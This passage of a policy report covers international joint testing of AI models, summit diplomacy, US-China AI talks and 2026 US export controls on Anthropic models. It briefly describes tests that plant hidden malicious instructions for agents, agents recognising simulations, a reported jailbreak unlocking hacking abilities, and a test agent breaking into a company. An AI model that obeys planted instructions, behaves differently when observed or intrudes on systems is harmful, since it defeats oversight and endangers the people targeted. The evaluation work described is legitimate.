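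Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, rather than to differences between graders. This is reassuring about the graders, but a poor translation can also change what a model writes. Most results also came from a single run, and there were few people to check each language.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity part of the exercise and ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tests, one developed by France. Japan and South Korea translated tests so that members could see whether language affected the model's ability. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned in its summary against treating any of the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. Having learned from the pilot, the members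 agreed on prompts for the cybersecurity tests beforehand, which saved them time reconciling results afterwards.

### Testing agents for fraud and hacking

The third exercise was the largest, and members published it when they met in Vancouver. Singapore led one part, which tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and Britain led the other, which tested hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

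In Singapore's part, some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were innocent but sent the agent to a file or website containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were also innocent but easy to get wrong, such as sending a document to one of two people with the same name. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not hurt anyone.

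The larger model passed 46% of the tests on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are well below those in the previous exercise, where the models only had to answer questions. Seah and colleagues think that agents may be harder to make safe, though the two exercises also used different models and tasks.

The pass rate is a poor measure of safety on its own because it also depends on competence. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, such as leaking a bank password, but also by refusing an innocent task or, in some tests, by being unable to use its tools properly. In the English tests, agents were unable to complete about 30% of the innocent tasks. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real tools.

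Network members used two automated graders in a joint testing exercise. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the graders' judgements differed from people's about 23% and 28% of the time on average. The graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, people recognised that moving money out of stolen accounts was malicious, but the graders classified it as innocent.

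For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models 40 professional-level tasks from one benchmark and 79 easier ones from another. They ran each task ten times, then varied the settings one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

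Repeated attempts were useful because the models were inconsistent. On the easier benchmark, each model's results varied between attempts on about half the tasks, so a single attempt at any of those tasks would have been unreliable. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. This may not hold for newer models such as Mythos Preview, which kept improving at much higher limits.

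### Who does the work?

The Network's members play different roles in joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the exercises.

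Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise it graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. To repeat the tests on a newer model, Kenya would need its own access to the model and enough computing power. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant this access and computing power, and letting it lead at least one part of an exercise.

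The public record may be incomplete, and Canada may have chosen its role, as possibly did Kenya. Dividing the work can also be sensible, since ten institutes running the same test would waste money. But members who never run models gain little practice in spotting the kind of software fault that lowered Singapore's maths score.

Participants published the full reports on the second and third exercises in mid-2025 and re-released them as research papers in January 2026, so the papers are not evidence of newer tests. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025. Since then, members have mainly published work on how others should run tests.

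### Why did the Network drop "safety" from its name?

Members confirmed in San Diego that they would rename the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025, attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. The government also linked the Network's work to public trust and the adoption of AI.

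The members may have retreated from safety. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of name and a shift in mandate away from "institutional safety frameworks". The later documents give this some support, since neither the 2026 consensus nor the guide provides for monitoring harms and safety incidents, which governments had discussed in Seoul. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the American centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

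The members may instead have chosen a name that describes what they were already doing. The pilot used school maths problems, and in all three exercises the institutes focused more on their methods than on whether the models were dangerous. The same ten members stayed, including the United States, which had removed "safety" from the name of its institute six months earlier. Governments can also agree on measurement more easily than on safety, because they can accept a way of measuring a model's hacking ability without accepting that anyone should restrict it.

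The second reading fits the joint exercises better, but the new name may still affect what members do next. An official who wants to propose joint work on loss of control can now draw less support from the Network's title. Even so, the change was probably worthwhile if it helped keep the United States involved, since most of the leading developers are American.

### What members agreed in February 2026

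The consensus published in February is mostly about good scientific practice. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that before designing a test, evaluators should decide its purpose and whether to measure a model's best or typical performance. They should check the results for faults, report each evaluation separately with its uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also make the main findings understandable to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures.

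Few researchers would object to any of this, but it was worth writing down. In the pilot, three experienced institutes got different results partly because they had not agreed on some settings in advance.

Members and companies left several questions unsettled. One was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how an ability could lead to real harm. The UK institute usually starts from one, but people at the meeting pointed out that some evaluations, such as those using public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all. The other questions were what to prioritise with limited resources, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

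Individual members have since proposed answers to three of these questions, and the AI Security Institute summarised the answers in July. France recommends working out which decision a test will inform and starting with quick tests. Canada argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding material such as weapons-related data sets and detailed jailbreaking methods. Singapore describes how to build realistic tests for complete systems. Each answer is the view of a single institute, and nobody has published a similar paper on risk models.

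### The guide to automated evaluation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around the time of its meeting in Seoul. The guide is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks and grade the answers with software. It builds on a draft by NIST, so American ideas have shaped it considerably, even though Britain coordinates the Network.

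Suppose a testing firm wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level chemistry questions and has found a public benchmark with 200 of them. Following the guide, it would:

1. Write down why it is testing the model and define exactly which ability it wants to measure.
2. Read some of the questions, check whether leading models already get nearly all of them right, and consider whether the model might have seen the answers in training.
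3. Divide the questions into separate groups, for example 4 for exploring how the model behaves, 146 for improving the prompts and settings, and 50 for the final test.
4. Compare the automated grader's marks with human marks on a sample of answers.
5. Do a small trial run before the full one, make several attempts at each question, and record the model's version, its provider and all the settings.
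6. Read the transcripts for refusals, cheating or signs that the model has recognised the test, and report the uncertainty with the score.

The third step keeps the firm from tuning its prompts to the questions it will score, but makes the final test smaller. If the model gets 80% of 50 questions right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so two careful firms could report noticeably different scores by chance. The members call the proportions a rule of thumb and say the number of questions matters more.

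Following the guide might well have exposed the fault in the pilot. The members advise evaluators to compare early results with published scores and to investigate large differences. A team that measured 89.9% on a maths test where others had reported about 96% would have had a reason to check its code.

The guide's main weakness is that it leaves out the methods institutes rely on for most of their work on severe risks. The members excluded tests of safeguards, of AI agents, and of how a model tends to behave, as well as expert assessments and studies of how much a model helps people. The guide corresponds roughly to the quick automated tests that the UK institute runs at the start of an evaluation.

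The guide also does not cover how to interpret results, although the members named interpretation as a shared task at the launch. Two evaluators could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Starting with the simplest kind of test is reasonable for a first guide, and the members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

### Who is missing?

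The ten members include the United States and several of the richest economies, but not China or India. Germany and Italy, which signed the Seoul Statement, are represented only through the EU. Members included Hindi and Telugu in the third testing exercise without an Indian institute to help write the tasks or check the grading.

China did not sign the Seoul Statement and has never been a member of the Network. It has no single government institute, but that does not fully explain its absence, since Kenya joined without one. China is unlikely to be invited while the United States belongs to the Network, because the United States aims to counter authoritarian influence.

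There are reasonable arguments for and against admitting China to the network. Chinese members could learn how other governments test for dangerous abilities, and some of that knowledge would help anyone who wanted to hide or exploit them. Members might also share less with each other if China joined. But most of the joint work has used public benchmarks and models that anyone can download, so it contains few secrets. Without China, the members also have no regular way to find out whether Chinese testers would get the same result from the same model. They could invite Chinese scientists to technical sessions without offering membership, as they did with scientists from other non-member governments at the launch.

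### Would one country accept another's results?

No Network agreement requires a member to accept another member's findings. In Seoul, governments said they wanted their technical methods to be compatible, which is a much weaker commitment than mutual recognition. Compatible methods let Japan understand a British result, but under mutual recognition Japan would rely on that result instead of running its own test.

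Under an OECD system that dates from 1981, participating countries accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory used an agreed test and followed agreed standards. National inspectors check whether laboratories follow those standards. The Network has begun to agree on how to test AI, but it has no inspectors and no standards that a laboratory must meet.

Recognizing other members' test results would currently make little difference in most member countries, because their institutes do not approve models. It would matter more in the EU, where developers that follow the Code of Practice must show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The Network's guide could help them do so, but it does not oblige the AI Office to accept another member's test as proof that a developer has complied with the law.

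The pilot also suggests that governments should be cautious about relying on each other's test results. The American and British reading scores were more than nine points apart, and neither country could have relied on the other's figure without knowing how the testers had prompted the model. Institutes can easily share such details for a public reading test, but not for tests on weapons or hacking, where they have good reasons to keep the questions secret and another government may have to take the result on trust.

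## How did the summits change, and where do the United States and China stand?

Institutes can compare test results even if their governments haven't agreed on how to respond to a bad result. Leaders began the summits partly to agree on this, but have since turned to other subjects. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries endorsed a declaration that does not mention frontier AI. The United States and China both signed it, although the United States had refused to sign the declaration that China signed in Paris a year earlier. Since May 2026, the two governments have also begun to discuss severe risks directly.

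### From severe risk to investment and access

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | What signatories wrote about frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Potential for catastrophic harm |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Two dangerous capabilities, and a plan for shared thresholds |
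| Paris statement (February 2025) | 58 countries | No | Yes | General support for safe AI, with no severe risk named |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | 86 countries | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The number of signatories rose as the passages on severe risk shrank, partly because later hosts invited more governments. Delegates from over 100 countries came to New Delhi, according to IAPS. The only texts that both the United States and China have signed are the first, from Bletchley, and the last, from New Delhi. They promised very little at Bletchley and nothing about frontier AI in New Delhi.

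The summits began to change in Seoul, where leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. In Paris, governments listed six priorities, including wider access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and a smaller environmental footprint. They wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent and ethical as well as safe. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the companies' commitments, but did not continue the work on thresholds.

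Investment became a large part of the programme. The EU used the Paris summit to promote InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. In New Delhi, India announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion in venture funding. IAPS sees a trend of hosts using the summits to attract and show off investment. A host that wants companies to build data centres has little reason to focus the summit on the dangers of their products.

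The New Delhi Declaration was the first from a summit in a developing country, and the Indian government wanted the summit to show "demonstrable impact". The declaration focuses on digital infrastructure and social inclusion, in language that IAPS describes as largely aspirational and borrowed from earlier UN resolutions. Both the declaration and the promises companies made at the summit had little to do with severe risk.

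### Why Britain and the United States did not sign in Paris

Abdel-Hameed Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, writes in Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that both governments thought the Paris statement lacked "operational clarity" and did not deal adequately with national security.

These objections explain Britain's refusal to sign better than that of the United States. Britain had started the summits out of concern about severe risks, and three days after Paris it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain might have signed a text that said more about the dangers of frontier models, but the United States probably would not have.

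Nawar argues that the United States refused to sign the Paris statement because it left room for constraints from above the nation state, and signed the New Delhi declaration because it did not. This is only partly convincing, since neither text is binding. The tone may have mattered more. The Paris signatories wanted closer coordination on international governance and emphasized inclusion and sustainability, two causes the new administration opposed at home. The development agenda in New Delhi was easier for it to accept, because countries that want more AI are potential customers for American products.

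### The case for a wider agenda

Most countries have almost no say in how anyone builds a frontier model. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. At a summit on the dangers of training such models, the other governments have little to decide. A health minister in a country without a developer can do more good by ensuring clinics have electricity, internet access and software in the local language.

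The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity (skills, infrastructure and public expertise) first, while most other groups put safety first. For the roughly 2.2 billion people who are still offline, the most likely harm from AI in the next few years may be missing out on benefits that others get.

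Capacity also matters for safety. When the UK institute warned that a model could take over a weakly defended network, governments needed specialists who could understand the warning and computer systems that could be updated. A country without them remains exposed, however good the institute's testing is. Kenya's limited part in the Network's joint exercises shows a related problem, since a government that can't run a model can't check anyone else's findings about it.

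There is also an argument from self-interest. Nawar warns that countries that don't help write standards now will later have to import rules that ignore their priorities. Rules written by a dozen rich governments would also have less authority elsewhere.

### Did development displace safety?

The critics' best evidence is the contrast between what executives said in New Delhi and what governments signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence, which can match people at all mental work, might arrive within five years, a shorter forecast than he gave the year before. Both men have a commercial interest in AI, but a government that took their forecasts even half seriously would expect a leaders' declaration to mention them.

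Plenty of forums already covered development. In one week in July 2026, Geneva hosted the UN dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society, all largely about access and use. The summits that began at Bletchley were unusual because leaders had created them to deal with severe risk. When the organisers shifted the focus away from that risk, the ministers who had promised in Seoul to work on thresholds no longer had a meeting where anyone would ask about their progress.

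The change cannot be attributed mainly to poorer countries, since France hosted the Paris summit and the G7, a group of rich democracies, moved in the same direction. At the G7's June 2026 summit in Évian, leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They spent much of their discussion of AI on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The final texts did not mention the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, although ministers had updated its reporting system in May.

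Omitting catastrophic harm is harder to defend than widening the agenda. The Bletchley Declaration covered food security and clean energy as well as catastrophic harm, and governments in New Delhi could have reaffirmed a sentence from it with little effect on anyone's development plans. The United States or another government might then have refused to sign. If so, the organisers gave up the summits' original purpose to get more signatories.

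### The American position

Under President Biden, the United States treated frontier AI as both a shared danger and a competition with China. It signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and was the first chair of the Network, while restricting China's access to advanced chips. President Trump's administration continued to compete but dropped most of the multilateral cooperation. At the New Delhi summit, the United States rejected global governance of AI and offered other countries American technology instead.

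Officials call this offer the "American AI stack", meaning the chips, models and infrastructure that an AI service needs. Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, argued that no country can realistically make all of these itself, but that a country could keep control of its own future by running the best American products on its own terms. The administration set up an export programme, a National Champions Initiative to connect foreign companies with the American stack, and a Tech Corps that adapts the Peace Corps volunteer model to technical assistance with AI. But countries that buy the stack also depend on American suppliers, and in 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to some of its newest models.

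Pax Silica is the part of this policy that most resembles an alliance. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths (metals used in electronics). Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

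The first practical project is a modest system to certify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed them through customs. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for it, beginning with a pilot in Panama. For now the members are organising trade, and none of this commits them to test a model or report an accident. Pax Silica might still matter for safety one day, since tracking where advanced chips go would give its members some information about who can train a frontier model.

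The administration became more interested in security during 2026, after models improved sharply at hacking. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model". The June executive order that created the classified threshold for hacking ability also lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. It orders the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and expressly rules out compulsory licences. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not say what officials should do with the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model is covered, and that it is unclear how the scheme fits with the US centre's testing agreements.

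This change in domestic policy has not made the United States more supportive of international rules. The administration wants to know what American companies' models can do, and to decide alone how to respond. On 2 September, the innovation ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, agreed a statement supporting pro-innovation policy, training, intellectual property, standards and investment in supply chains. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports the statement and presents it as the American answer to China. In November, Trump was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

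### The Chinese position

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations but not the Bletchley testing plan or the ministerial statement in Seoul. Beijing may object less to the subject of severe risk than to the groups that were dealing with it, which would explain this pattern. The testing plan and the Network came from the United States and its partners. Through its Global AI Governance Initiative, China has pressed for a larger role for developing countries and an end to barriers such as the American chip controls.

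China's delegation was smaller and quieter in New Delhi than in Paris. Chen Jiachang, the vice minister who led it, again argued for global cooperation and open-source models. IAPS suggests that the Chinese New Year holiday was one reason for the low profile. China may also have been saving its effort for its own organisation.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Asia Times mentions AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, which are probably the signatories other than China.

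Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At the conference where countries signed the agreement, China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries. It also released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. This approach fits what governments told the UN they wanted. It also helps Chinese companies, because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese open models may well buy Chinese cloud services and chips later.

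WAICO and Pax Silica, sometimes described as rival blocs, offer different things. Members of Pax Silica mostly own mines, factories, ports or chip designs that the United States wants in its supply chain. WAICO appeals to countries that want access to AI and a say in decisions about it. Neither gives its members a way to find out whether a model is safe.

China has also moved into testing. Alongside the July meetings in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation resources. This overlaps with the Network's work. If both efforts grow, governments could end up with two sets of methods and no easy way to compare the results.

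### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had done with climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised discussion of risk and national security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two sides never scheduled a second round of AI talks after Trump returned to office.

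Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC that the aim was a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". This was a shrewd choice because it let both sides talk about terrorists and criminals instead of what their own armies and spies do with AI. He also described the joint project in terms Beijing would be unlikely to use, saying that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would build American values into best practice and then spread it around the world.

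Officials next discussed AI in September, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. At the White House on 24 September, the presidents set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI) and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States promised another exchange by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

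The two presidents wanted different things from the September talks. Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was also unfinished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would tell the other.

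On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the most promising item so far for frontier AI risk. The presidents then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The result Bessent announced the next day concerned the military use of AI, not pre-release testing.

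Bessent's account of the military agreement is ambiguous. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says it covers "any military decisions" and then only major operations. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets after ten seconds could also count as "involved". Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On paper, though, the agreement extends the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons.

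Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The talks went ahead anyway. For now, both governments seem able to keep competition over chips separate from communication about accidents. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

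### Which risks could the two states manage together?

The obvious place for the United States and China to start cooperating is on preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals. Neither government wants an amateur to make a virus or a gang to disrupt the banking system, and neither would have to limit itself much to help prevent this. They could compare ways of testing whether a model helps a novice with biology, or warn each other about new methods of getting past safeguards. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes this case in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by Chinese scholars, and calls cyberattacks and biology the two most pressing dangers.

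Even this is difficult, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. If the two sides agreed that a certain biological ability was too dangerous to spread, Chinese developers might have to withhold the weights of their best models, while American companies that already keep theirs private would change very little. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the rule served American business. Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

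Accidents are probably the most practical subject. Xiao worries that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. In July 2026, an agent from an American test broke into an American start-up. If it had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States and had no quick way of knowing that nobody had ordered it. A call within hours could prevent retaliation and would reveal very little about how the model works.

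For this channel to work, someone first has to notice the accident, which none of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had done. The developer then has to tell the US government, which has to be willing to admit to a rival that an American product did the damage. The rival has to believe it was an accident, even though a state would also say that after a failed attack. An agreed list of reportable incidents and a deadline for reporting them would help, as would using the channel for minor incidents before a disaster happens.

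The principle the two states have most clearly accepted is human control of nuclear command. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He suggests going through the steps of a decision to find where AI would be most dangerous, and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle too. But neither side will show the other its command systems, so each would have to take the other's word. He therefore recommends building on the principle rather than rushing into military cooperation, and sees more room for progress on civilian risks.

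The two governments disagree less about loss of control than one might expect. Since October 2019, Chinese and American experts have discussed AI and security in 14 rounds of unofficial talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Xiao reports that many on both sides share the same concerns. The scholars are not neutral, and Xiao asks only Washington to change its mindset. Still, officials could compare tests for deception or self-replication without revealing how to build a better model.

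Sharing anything more than test methods would be harder. In 2026 the White House accused foreign actors based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation (training one model on another's answers). A government that believes this will not let Chinese testers query an unreleased American model thousands of times, even if that is the best way to check it for dangerous behaviour.

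Each government might also ask the other to stop hacking with AI, but neither is likely to agree. Neither could easily detect a violation, and both countries' intelligence agencies would lose a useful tool by complying.

Mutual limits on how fast companies develop frontier models are at least as difficult. Bessent says that China is substantially behind, but the Fudan University researchers cite Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on a popular ranking in March 2026. The United States would give up an advantage by slowing down if Bessent is right, and could lose its lead after a delay of a few months if the gap is as small as the researchers say. Either way, it would want proof that China had slowed down too, but the two governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident.

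## What happens when cooperation depends on goodwill?

Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to test frontier models together, and no other pair of governments has worked as closely on this. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American officials had reviewed them. Britain had no law or treaty to invoke. By 11 October the White House had reportedly changed its mind. Earlier, in the summer of 2026, the United States had set up a voluntary scheme for early access to models and used compulsory powers against one developer.

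### The American scheme for early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed the signing from 21 May because of concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order cut the government's time to review a model from the 90 days originally proposed to 30. Even so, Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a fundamental change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

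Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give officials access to it for up to 30 days and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. The White House said that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance", a requirement to get permission before release.

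Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", although Taft describes a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could start on 1 September, two months before the public release. A foreign testing institute might count as one of the other trusted partners, in which case the order itself would give American officials access first.

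Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official confirmed the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration then declined to publish it. By 9 September, prominent organisations on the left and right had written to ask for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Outsiders therefore know the scheme's outline, but not what happens if officials find a serious problem on day 29.

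The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger.

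### The June export controls

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a compulsory power. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from its two newest models: Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

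Anthropic and the administration gave very different accounts of the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specifics, but that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the technique it had reviewed consisted mainly of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In the administration's much more serious account, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Amazon would not discuss what it had told the government. Without the technical evidence, outsiders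 cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

Testers from both governments had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic says the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. None found a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. The ban, read literally, then applied to the British testers who had helped.

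The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose because it kept allies from using the models for cyber defence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

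The administration let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). GovConWire reported that Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including one on access to models before release. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed that the United States was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it would not.

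Anthropic at first selected the members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. By July the White House was deciding who could use the most capable models, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

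Both accounts could be accurate, since choosing a model's first users is different from approving its release. The order provides for officials and developers to choose those users together. The accounts differ mainly on whether a developer could refuse. After the June controls, a developer had good reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

### How Britain lost early access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The UK institute had not tested it. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites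 a Financial Times report that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision. Around the same time, it gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the institute did test OpenAI's newest model, Astra, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out, and that OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "critical". Danger alone therefore does not explain why Britain got Astra and not Mythos 5.1.

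In public, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Some officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

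Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official noted that the companies were American and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

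A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, director of the UK institute, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

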